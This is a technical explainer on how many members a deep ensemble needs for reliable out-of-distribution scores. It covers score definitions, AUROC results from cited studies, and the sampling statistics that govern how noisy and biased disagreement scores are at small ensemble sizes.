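# How many models a deep ensemble needs for reliable out-of-distribution scores

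## What is a deep ensemble, and how does it score unfamiliar inputs?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share the same design and training data but are trained separately from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of the networks' predictions. Engineers build deep ensembles partly because this average tends to be more accurate than a single network's prediction, and partly because disagreement among the networks is a sign that the training data probably did not determine the answer. They often use this disagreement to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Each additional network requires another full training run, so it matters how many networks are needed for reliable detection.

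### Catching inputs that belong to no class

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its final step, the softmax, converts the raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, study the sorting of industrial parts by camera. The list of classes has no entry for "none of these", so when a factory introduces a new part, the classifier labels it as one of the old parts, often with a high probability.

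An input like the new part is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution. A known part in unusual lighting falls in between and is called shifted data, and one of the listed classes is still correct for it. No listed class is correct for an OOD input, so any prediction is invalid, as Xia and Bouganis point out in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). The right response would be some form of "I don't know", which Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), describe as the goal of the field.

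Engineers approximate that response with a score and a threshold. For each input *x*, they compute a novelty score *U(x)*, which should be higher when the input is OOD, and they raise an alarm when *U(x)* reaches a threshold *t*. They do not know in advance which OOD inputs the system will meet, so they usually set *t* using familiar data. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes one convention, which is to set *t* so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. The other 5% then cause false alarms.

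The simplest score needs only one network. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability as the score and treated a low value as a sign that the input might be misclassified or out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still not easy to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading the probability as a literal degree of confidence, because its average was misleadingly high on wrong answers and OOD inputs. It can still rank inputs usefully, which is what a detector needs.

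### How the members come to differ

Committees of neural networks go back at least to 1990. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned them into a method for measuring uncertainty. The core of the method is to train *M* networks of the same design, each starting from its own random weights and trained on the whole training set in its own random order. Each network is a member, and *M* is the ensemble size. The members never interact during training, so they can all train in parallel.

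Networks with the same design and training data end up different because the error surface has many separate low regions, and the random starting weights and data order determine which one training reaches. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe these regions as distinct solutions with high barriers of error between them. The solutions all fit the training data, but training does not force them to agree on other inputs.

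Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and random data order made the members varied enough. They also tried bagging, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample of *N* examples, drawn with replacement from the original *N*, contains only about 63% of the original examples, so each member trains on fewer distinct ones.

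Ideally, the members agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the desired behaviour with a model of a sine curve trained only on inputs between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions go wrong and its stated uncertainty grows. But the method doesn't guarantee this behaviour. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement is computed without explicitly comparing the new input with the training inputs. If all the members extrapolate in the same way, they will agree even on an input far from the training data, and the ensemble's score won't flag it as unfamiliar.

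### From predictions to scores

Suppose there are *K* classes, and let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member *m* gives to class *k* for one particular input. The ensemble's prediction is the average

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}.$$

The ensemble version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's score is the largest averaged class probability, $\max_k \bar p_k$. It should be low on unfamiliar inputs, so the novelty score is $1-\max_k \bar p_k$.

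Total entropy uses the whole averaged prediction instead of its largest entry:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k .$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0 when that prediction puts all its probability on one class, and reaches its maximum, ln *K* nats, when all *K* classes are equally likely. Papers also call it total or predictive uncertainty.

Average member entropy applies the same formula to each member first and averages afterwards:

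$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

This measures the uncertainty in individual members' predictions, for example when a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7. Researchers call it data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty.

Disagreement is what remains:

$$I = H(\bar p) - A.$$

Its technical name is mutual information, and papers treat it as a measure of knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis show that *I* equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when all members make the same prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of those divergences, which is *M* times larger than the average, so readers cannot compare it directly between ensembles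 of different sizes.

Regression networks output a number $f_m$ instead of class probabilities, and there disagreement is the variance of the members' outputs around their mean $\bar f$:

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (f_m - \bar f)^2 .$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies this formula to ten networks that predict how a car's bumper beam behaves in a crash. In some designs, each member also estimates the variance of the noise in the data. Adding *V* to the average of these noise variances gives a total variance, the regression counterpart of total entropy. Variance is also used in classification. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes the variance of each class probability across five members and sums these variances.

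Two five-member ensembles on a two-class problem show how the scores can differ. In the first, every member predicts (0.6, 0.4). In the second, three members predict (1, 0) and two predict (0, 1).

| | All five predict (0.6, 0.4) | Three predict (1, 0), two predict (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Maximum averaged probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.673 | 0.673 |
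| Average member entropy (nats) | 0.673 | 0 |
| Disagreement, as mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.673 |
| Variance of the first class's probability | 0 | 0.24 |

*JUCAL* (2026) likens the first situation to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to diagnose, and the second to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. The maximum averaged probability and total entropy are the same in both, so neither score distinguishes an ambiguous but familiar input from one for which the training data did not lead the members to the same prediction. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg warn that total entropy can be actively misleading as an OOD score.

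### Measuring how well a score separates

That argument implies that disagreement should be the best detector. Researchers can check this with the usual measure of detection, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it.

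A second measure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of familiar inputs flagged as OOD when the threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Some papers treat familiar inputs as the positives instead. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. This swap changes the false-positive rate but not the AUROC, so it is worth checking which inputs each paper counts as positives before comparing their results.

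Xia and Bouganis tested the scores with five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They used nine OOD datasets, which ranged from similar-looking objects to colonoscopy frames and random noise. Averaged over the nine, the AUROC was 0.882 for total entropy, 0.881 for average member entropy, 0.860 for the entropy of a single network, and 0.835 for disagreement. The gap was much wider in the false-positive rate, which was 79% for disagreement and 58% for total entropy.

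The formula for *I* helps to explain this, because disagreement can be large only if members are individually confident in different classes. On most of the unfamiliar photographs, each member was unsure by itself, which limited how much they could disagree. The exception was a dataset whose makers had selected images because a trained ResNet was confident about them, and disagreement did best on that dataset.

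The scores ranked differently on hospital records. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested whether a five-member ensemble could distinguish newborns' records from familiar intensive-care records, and mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for maximum probability. The two-class argument therefore holds for some data but not for others, and any claim about how many members are enough has to specify the score. The variance score had the largest relative difference in means, 2.72 times higher on newborns against 2.32 times for mutual information. But its AUROC was slightly lower than mutual information's, at 0.750, because its scores also varied more within each group.

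### A different question: would the score come out the same again?

The hospital test used only one trained ensemble, so it could not measure how much the results would vary if the ensemble were retrained. Its AUROC measures how well that ensemble ranked newborns above other patients, but not whether a second ensemble, trained the same way on the same data, would give a particular newborn a similar score.

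"Reliable" can refer to separation, which is how well the scores distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or to repeatability, which is how closely the scores of two independently trained ensembles of the same size agree on the same inputs. Evidence that the scores have one property does not show that they have the other.

If retraining the ensemble with the three-to-two split produces a four-to-one split instead, the averaged prediction becomes (0.8, 0.2) and disagreement falls from 0.673 to 0.500. With a threshold of 0.6, the ensemble no longer flags the input, although neither the input nor the training data has changed. Such swings partly cancel over thousands of inputs, so two ensembles can have the same AUROC and still flag different inputs. This may not matter to someone filtering a large image archive, but it probably will to a doctor who wants to know why a particular patient's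 scan was flagged.

Adding members can make an ensemble's results less dependent on which networks it contains, even after prediction quality has mostly stopped improving. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found that four members gave about 85% of the improvement in prediction quality that eight gave, and that the other four mainly reduced this dependence. The paper did not measure out-of-distribution detection.

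### Where the number five comes from

The common default of five members comes from the paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which recommends it in a line of pseudocode and gives no derivation. The experiments do make five look sensible for prediction. On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so five members gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did.

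Their tests on unfamiliar inputs were less exact. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and trained on dogs and tested on other ImageNet classes. For each pair, they plotted the distribution of total entropy at several ensemble sizes. On the letters, entropy rose as *M* grew, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less compute because it runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off each time. This is encouraging, but separation also depends on the scores of familiar inputs, and they reported no AUROC.

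Results in an appendix to the same paper suggest that five networks can be too few to estimate a spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five and ten regression networks, using the variance of the members' predictions as the uncertainty. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the typical error was almost the same (3.09 with five networks, 3.10 with ten). The negative log-likelihood, which grows when true values fall far outside the spread, dropped from 17.28 to 10.61, so the extra networks improved the spread even though they didn't improve the prediction. A single network trained to output its own variance still did better, scoring 2.55, because disagreement between members leaves out the noise in the data.

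The other usual citation for five models is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison of uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising data. The researchers used ten models in their main experiments, but they also tried sizes up to 50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found that five models were enough for most of the gain, and cautiously recommended that about five "may be sufficient". They judged each size by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, as they blurred the test images more and more. These images were shifted data, but each still belonged to one of the ten classes, so the test did not measure how well ensembles of different sizes detect inputs from outside those classes.

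Ovadia and colleagues got less reassuring results on inputs that were fully OOD. When they trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, most methods confidently classified the letters as digits. Ensembles did best in a genomics test with 10 known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a probability of at least 0.9 were correct.

So the two papers support five as a reasonable size for better predictions. Neither measured how AUROC changes with ensemble size or how far one input's score would move after retraining. Five has still remained the default. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning and give five as the common size, with diminishing returns beyond it. They add that the advantage over other methods shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.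 *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) also gives five as the typical minimum for ensemble methods.

Practice in 2026 varies more than that. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software package for uncertainty methods, uses ten members. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of sleep scoring, also uses ten, after testing sizes from 1 to 15 and finding that classification improved little beyond ten. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), which outlines tumours in brain scans, uses three because each training run takes about 29 hours.

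## How much does the score depend on which models happened to be trained?

Whether three, five or ten members give a steady score is a sampling problem. Training one design on one dataset can produce a huge population of different networks, one for each choice of starting weights and data order, and an ensemble is a random sample of *M* of them. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) defines the deep ensemble as the average over all possible starting weights, which a set of *M* trained networks only estimates. The members' disagreement on an input likewise estimates σ², the variance of the outputs for that input across the whole population.

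This population keeps the training data fixed, but a different dataset would also have led to different networks. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) call the variation from randomness in training procedural variability, and the variation from the dataset data variability. On five small regression benchmarks, they found that procedural variability was larger, although they checked only one input per dataset. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) measures the two separately by training *B* networks on the full dataset and then *B* more on each of *B* resampled versions. Repeatability concerns only procedural variability, because the second ensemble trains on the same data as the first.

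### The chi-squared law

Suppose that the members' outputs for one input, $f_1, \dots, f_M$, are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². The usual estimate of σ² is the sample variance,

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2 .$$

The disagreement score *V* divides by *M* instead of *M* − 1, which makes it too low on average. But this scales every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the relative error or the ranking of inputs.

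If the population mean were known, each output's distance from it, divided by σ and squared, would be the square of a standard Gaussian variable. The sum of *k* independent squares of this kind follows the chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. Here the mean $\bar f$ comes from the outputs themselves, so the *M* distances from it always add up to zero and only *M* − 1 of them can vary freely. The result is

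$$s^2 \sim \sigma^2\,\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}.$$

A chi-squared variable with *k* degrees of freedom has mean *k* and variance 2*k*. So *s*² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴/(*M* − 1), and its standard error as a fraction of the true value is

$$\frac{\text{standard error of } s^2}{\sigma^2}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}} .$$

The true variance cancels out, so the percentage error is the same whether the members nearly agree on an input or differ widely.

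| Members (*M*) | Relative standard error | Range of *s*²/σ² in 95% of ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 0.001 to 5.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.47 to 1.7 |
| 51 | 20% | 0.65 to 1.4 |
| 201 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.2 |

These errors are large at the ensemble sizes people use, and they shrink slowly. Halving the error takes about four times as many members, so going from 20% to 10% means training another 150 networks.

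An engineer observes *s*² and wants to know σ². Huang and colleagues invert the law to get a confidence interval for σ². With five members, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the observed variance. In their experiments on artificial data, they averaged five networks to make a prediction but trained 50 to estimate the variance, which narrows the interval to between 0.70 and 1.55 times the observed variance.

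All of this depends on the outputs being roughly Gaussian, which in theory they should be for very wide networks. Before training, a wide network's output is the sum of many small random terms, so it is close to Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, training changes the output only by a fixed linear operation, so the output stays Gaussian. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* to prove the chi-squared law for infinitely wide networks, as a step towards relating ensembles to random network distillation, which takes less computation.

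Their proof also assumes that training takes infinitesimally small steps and uses the whole dataset at each one, so it doesn't account for random data order. It also excludes feature learning, the gradual change in what a network's hidden layers respond to, which disappears at infinite width. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to ordinary networks. In their simulation, they trained 512 small networks to approximate the true variance, and by the law even that many leaves a standard error of about 6%.

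### Averages are steadier than spreads

Maximum averaged probability and total entropy are computed from the members' average prediction, and an average is much easier to estimate than a variance. Huang and colleagues show that averaging *M* networks divides the variance due to training by *M*, so the standard error of the average is σ/√*M*, where σ is the standard deviation due to training.

*Learning Interpretable PDE Representations for Generative Reconstructions with Structured Sparsity* (2026) averages random samples from a generative model to reconstruct physical fields, and uses the same formula to choose a sample size. Keeping the standard error of an average below a fraction η of the standard deviation takes at least 1/η² samples, which is 25 for η = 0.2. This number isn't directly comparable to the 51 members that a variance needs for a 20% error, because the error of the average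 is 20% of the standard deviation, which is often small compared with the average, while the error of the variance is 20% of the whole score.

For example, suppose that networks trained on the same data give an input's most likely class a probability of 0.90 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of five members then has a standard error of 0.022. In a two-class problem, this gives a relative error of about 22% for the novelty score $1-\max_k \bar p_k$ and about 15% for total entropy. The relative error of the variance across members is 71%. All three errors fall at about the same rate as *M* grows, but the errors of the two scores computed from the average are much smaller to begin with.

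A small relative error doesn't by itself make a score a good detector, because ranking depends on how large the noise is compared with the gap between inputs. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) gives the relevant formula for Gaussian noise. If two inputs have true scores a distance *d* apart and each measured score has independent noise with standard deviation *e*, the chance of ranking them correctly is

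$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2\,e}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy.

An unfamiliar input might have an average probability of 0.80, with the same standard deviation of 0.05 between networks. Its true novelty score is then 0.20, twice that of the familiar input. An ensemble of five ranks the two inputs correctly 99.9% of the time, and a single network does so 92% of the time. The ranking works only because the unfamiliar input lowers the average probability. If the two inputs differed only in the spread between networks, an averaged score could not detect the difference, however many members the ensemble had.

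### From noise to wrong rankings

Disagreement can use that difference in spread, but it has to estimate it first. Take one familiar input with true variance σ² and one unfamiliar input with true variance *r*σ², where *r* is greater than 1. The ensemble ranks them correctly when the unfamiliar input has the larger sample variance. Writing each sample variance as its true value times its own chi-squared factor, this happens when

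$$\frac{\chi^2_{\text{familiar}}/(M-1)}{\chi^2_{\text{unfamiliar}}/(M-1)} < r .$$

If the two sample variances are independent, the ratio on the left follows the *F*-distribution with (*M* − 1, *M* − 1) degrees of freedom, and the chance of a correct ranking is exactly *P*(*F* < *r*). With three members, this chance is *r*/(1 + *r*), or 4/5 when the true variances differ by a factor of four.

| Members (*M*) | Correct ranking, *r* = 4 | Correct ranking, *r* = 2 |
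|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.741 |
| 7 | 0.942 | 0.790 |
| 11 | 0.980 | 0.855 |
| 21 | 0.998 | 0.935 |

When the variance doubles on the unfamiliar input, as in the second column, five members rank the pair correctly 74% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the earlier example, where an averaged score doubled.

These numbers would be the expected AUROC if every familiar input had the same true variance and every unfamiliar input had *r* times that variance. Real datasets contain a mixture of ratios, including some below 1, so measured AUROC curves may not follow either column.

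The calculation is slightly pessimistic in one respect, because the same members score both inputs and their outputs on the two are usually correlated. A correlation in either direction tends to make the two sample variances too high or too low together, which makes the correct order more likely.

The returns diminish quickly when *r* is 4. Going from three members to five corrects almost 10 in every 100 pairs, while going from 11 to 21 corrects fewer than two, because hardly any wrong pairs are left. When *r* is 2, going from 11 to 21 still corrects eight in every 100. So "diminishing returns beyond five" is a reasonable description only when the variances differ greatly.

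Logarithms make the pattern easier to see. The true values of ln *s*² for the two inputs are ln *r* apart, whatever the ensemble size, and the noise in the measured gap has a standard deviation of about $2/\sqrt{M-2}$ once *M* is more than a handful. This gives the approximation

$$P(\text{correct ranking}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\tfrac12 \ln r\,\sqrt{M-2}\right).$$

Halving ln *r* therefore requires about four times as many members for the same accuracy. To rank 95% of pairs correctly, an ensemble needs 8 members when *r* is 4, 25 when *r* is 2, and nearly 70 when *r* is 1.5. If the unfamiliar input's variance is only 10% higher (*r* = 1.1), it needs about 1,200.

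The same distribution also determines how repeatable the score is. Two separately trained ensembles have the same true variance on a given input, so the ratio of their sample variances follows the *F*-distribution. With five members each, there is a 52% chance that one score will be at least double the other. The chance falls to 29% with 11 members and 13% with 21.

With a fixed alarm threshold, these swings can change whether an input is flagged. Suppose an input's true variance is twice the threshold, so a perfect estimate would flag it. A five-member ensemble misses it 26% of the time, an 11-member one 11% and a 21-member one 3%. Two separately trained ensembles of the same size reach different decisions about it 39%, 19% and 6% of the time, respectively.

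### How steady real rankings are

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, tested how ensemble size affects the uncertainty rankings from networks that predict which proteins bind to a piece of RNA. They trained ten members, ranked the test sequences by the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability, and recomputed the ranking with fewer members. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Compared with the full ensemble, tau was 0.77 for two members, 0.83 for three and 0.90 for five. A tau of 0.90 means that about 5% of pairs changed order.

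The rankings agreed much more closely than the *F*-distribution table might suggest. One reason is that the smaller ensembles were subsets of the ten, so their rankings shared much of the same noise. Two ensembles with no members in common would agree less. Another is that the true differences between inputs were probably very large. Most of the standard deviations in the study were below 0.01, but a few reached 0.4. A standard deviation 40 times larger means a variance 1,600 times larger, and three members would almost never rank two inputs that far apart in the wrong order. Small ensembles can therefore produce a reliable overall ranking even when the order of similar inputs is close to random.

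Saran and colleagues also trained ten-member ensembles on human RNA and tested whether they could recognise coronavirus sequences as unfamiliar, repeating the test with five random seeds. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human sequences, the ensembles caught 19% to 29% of viral sequences, so the share caught varied more between seeds than the AUROC did.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide this kind of noise. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) varied the ensemble size from 2 to 50 on tabular data and found that entropy-based uncertainty stayed fairly stable. But it measured overall levels of uncertainty, where errors on individual inputs largely cancel. For image data, it averaged the results of all 252 five-member ensembles that could be formed from ten predictions, which removes most of the differences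 between ensembles.

### When the law is wrong

The chi-squared law is too optimistic when the outputs have heavy tails, meaning that values far from the mean are more common than under a Gaussian. A single unusual member can then dominate the variance, and the score depends on whether the ensemble happens to include one. For outputs with excess kurtosis κ, a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a Gaussian, the relative standard error becomes

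$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}+\frac{\kappa}{M}} .$$

With κ = 3, the error at five members rises from 71% to 105%, and reaching 20% takes about 125 members instead of 51.

Finite width can itself cause departures from a Gaussian distribution. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that the corrections to the infinite-width theory involve products of Gaussian variables, which are not Gaussian. How much this matters depends on the network. Huang and colleagues report experiments that supported the Gaussian assumption, but they used a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, which is much closer to the theory than a modern image classifier is.

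Class probabilities cause a different problem because they can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose that 10% of the networks that training could produce confidently assign an input to class B, and the rest confidently assign it to class A. The true variance of class A's probability is 0.09. But there is a 59% chance that all five members of an ensemble will choose class A, in which case the disagreement is zero and the score doesn't indicate that the input is unusual. With 20 members, the chance is still 12%. The score is also coarse, since five such networks can produce only three different values of the variance.

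Bounded outputs increase the relative error mostly when few models disagree with the rest. If the population splits evenly between the two classes, κ is −2 and the relative error at five members falls to 32%. In the study by Saran and colleagues, 7% of the RNA sequences in one comparison had a mutual information of exactly zero even with ten members, so the score can't rank those sequences against one another.

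Scores that combine many outputs can be less noisy than the table suggests. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, each member predicts a complete physical field, with a value at every point. The paper warns that the number of members affects the stability of the variance, particularly in the small ensembles that are practical for large models. Adding up the variances across the field averages out some of that noise. For *D* independent outputs with equal variances, the relative error of the sum is

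$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{D(M-1)}} .$$

Ten such outputs reduce the error of a five-member ensemble from 71% to 22%, about what 41 members would achieve with one output.

Zanger and colleagues prove that the outputs of an infinitely wide network are in fact independent, even though they share all the hidden layers. In ordinary networks they are usually correlated, and neighbouring points in a physical field tend to be wrong together. *D* then has to be replaced by an effective number of outputs,

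$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs across the population of networks and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $D_{\text{eff}}$ equals *D* when the outputs are independent with equal variances, and falls to 1 when they all move in step.

Mutual information benefits from the same averaging, because when disagreement is small it is approximately a weighted sum of the variances of the class probabilities:

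$$I \approx \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{v_k}{\bar p_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the variance of class *k*'s probability across members. But a long list of classes does not guarantee much of a reduction in noise. If the members of a 1,000-class ensemble hesitate only between "wolf" and "husky", one probability falls by exactly as much as the other rises. The effective number of outputs is then 1, and the error with five members is back to about 71%.

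## Do small ensembles understate disagreement?

Random error raises the scores of some inputs and lowers those of others, so much of it cancels in an average over many inputs. Small ensembles also understate disagreement on average, and averaging over inputs does not remove this error. It arises because the usual score is a plug-in estimate, which treats the *M* members as if they were every network that training could produce.

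### The shortfall in the variance

The plug-in variance *V* measures each member's distance from the ensemble's own mean $\bar f$, not from μ, the mean of the whole population of networks. The ensemble's mean sits in the middle of whichever outputs the ensemble happens to contain, so the members are closer to it than to μ. The exact relation is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\mu)^2=\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2+M(\bar f-\mu)^2 .$$

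Averaged over all possible ensembles, the left side is *M*σ². The last term is σ², because the mean of *M* networks has variance σ²/*M*. That leaves (*M* − 1)σ² for the middle sum, and dividing by *M* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\sigma^2 .$$

Unlike the chi-squared law, this result doesn't require Gaussian outputs. The factor is 0.80 with five members and 0.95 with twenty. If an engineer sets an alarm threshold with five members and later expands the ensemble to twenty, the scores rise by about 19% on average, even though the networks disagree no more than before.

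Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* removes the error in the variance. *Deep Ensembles vs. Committees for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural-Network Force Fields* (2023) describes this corrected variance as part of the standard method for networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms. The standard deviation, which is the square root of this variance, is still about 6% too low on average for five Gaussian outputs.

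### The shortfall in mutual information

Mutual information has no such fixed factor. Its shortfall depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one distribution, *p*, from another, *q*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Write $\bar p_M$ for the averaged prediction of *M* members and $\bar p_\infty$ for the average over the whole population, with $I_M$ and $I_\infty$ for the corresponding disagreements. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that

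$$I_\infty-\mathbb{E}[I_M]=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p_M\,\|\,\bar p_\infty)\big]\ge 0 .$$

Average member entropy is correct on average at any ensemble size because it is a simple mean over members, so the whole shortfall in disagreement comes from total entropy. $\bar p_M$ varies around $\bar p_\infty$ from one ensemble to the next, and because entropy is concave, the average entropy of $\bar p_M$ is lower than the entropy of $\bar p_\infty$. Total entropy is too low by the same number of nats as disagreement, but this is a smaller share of total entropy whenever the members' own predictions are uncertain.

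When the members' predictions are close together, the shortfall is about $I_\infty/M$, because the variance of each averaged class probability is 1/*M* of the variance between single networks, and the KL divergence shrinks in proportion. The ensemble's mutual information is therefore about (*M* − 1)/*M* of $I_\infty$, and the variance among its members is too low by the same factor.

The plug-in score can fall short by much more when a few networks confidently predict a different class from the rest. In the earlier population, 10% of the networks assign probability 1 to class B and the rest assign probability 1 to class A, so the true disagreement is 0.325 nats. The table compares the average plug-in scores with their true values.

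| Members (*M*) | Variance, share of true value | Mutual information, share of true value (10% dissent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With five members, mutual information loses a third of its value instead of a fifth, mainly because most such ensembles have no member that disagrees with the rest and so score zero. If the population splits evenly between the classes, the loss with five members is only 17%.

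### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

These shortfalls are averages, and a particular ensemble can score too high. An ensemble of five with one dissenter scores 0.500 on this input, above the true 0.325. But Christensen and colleagues also found limits that hold for every ensemble of a given size.

The first is a ceiling. Imagine choosing a member at random, letting it draw a class from its predicted probabilities, and telling someone only the class. Disagreement is the amount of information this person gains about which member was chosen. There are only *M* members to tell apart, so the gain can't exceed ln *M*. The message is one of *K* classes, so it can't exceed ln *K* either:

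$$I\le\ln\min(K,M).$$

The measured disagreement among five members cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, even with 1,000 classes, where the limit for an unlimited ensemble is 6.91 nats. Five members reach 1.61 nats only if each assigns all its probability to a different class.

*Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) derives a ln *M* limit by a different route and argues that it makes disagreement saturate, so that mildly and severely unfamiliar inputs can get similar scores. The paper illustrates this with five small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but the networks did not disagree systematically more on them than on the CIFAR-10 images. The limit isn't needed to explain this overlap, because members that are each unsure can't disagree much, however many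 there are, as Xia and Bouganis's results on ImageNet suggest.

The second limit affects confident predictions. If every member assigns probability 1 to a single class, average member entropy is zero and the averaged prediction depends only on how many members predict each class. Five members can split in seven ways, from 5–0 to 1–1–1–1–1, so disagreement can take only seven values: 0, 0.500, 0.673, 0.950, 1.055, 1.332 and 1.609 nats. With two classes, only the first three are possible.

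To score between these values, at least one member has to hedge. Suppose that one member gives probability *s* to a second class while the others stay certain. Its own entropy is

$$h(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s),$$

and it adds *h*(*s*)/*M* to the average member entropy. As *s* goes from 0 to 1, the ensemble moves along a curve from one all-certain division to the next, for example from 5–0 to 4–1. Since *h*(*s*) is at most ln 2, average member entropy on such a curve never exceeds ln(2)/*M*, which is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.035 for twenty.

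Christensen and colleagues prove, for any number of classes, the ceiling, the list of all-certain values and the ln(2)/*M* bound on the curves. They also argue that no combination can lie beyond the curves, but they prove this only for two classes. In that case, if two members both hedge, shifting a little probability between them can lower their combined entropy without changing the averaged prediction. The lowest average member entropy for a given total entropy must therefore come from an ensemble with at most one hedging member. For three or more classes the claim is a conjecture, although simulations and the predictions of trained networks agree with it.

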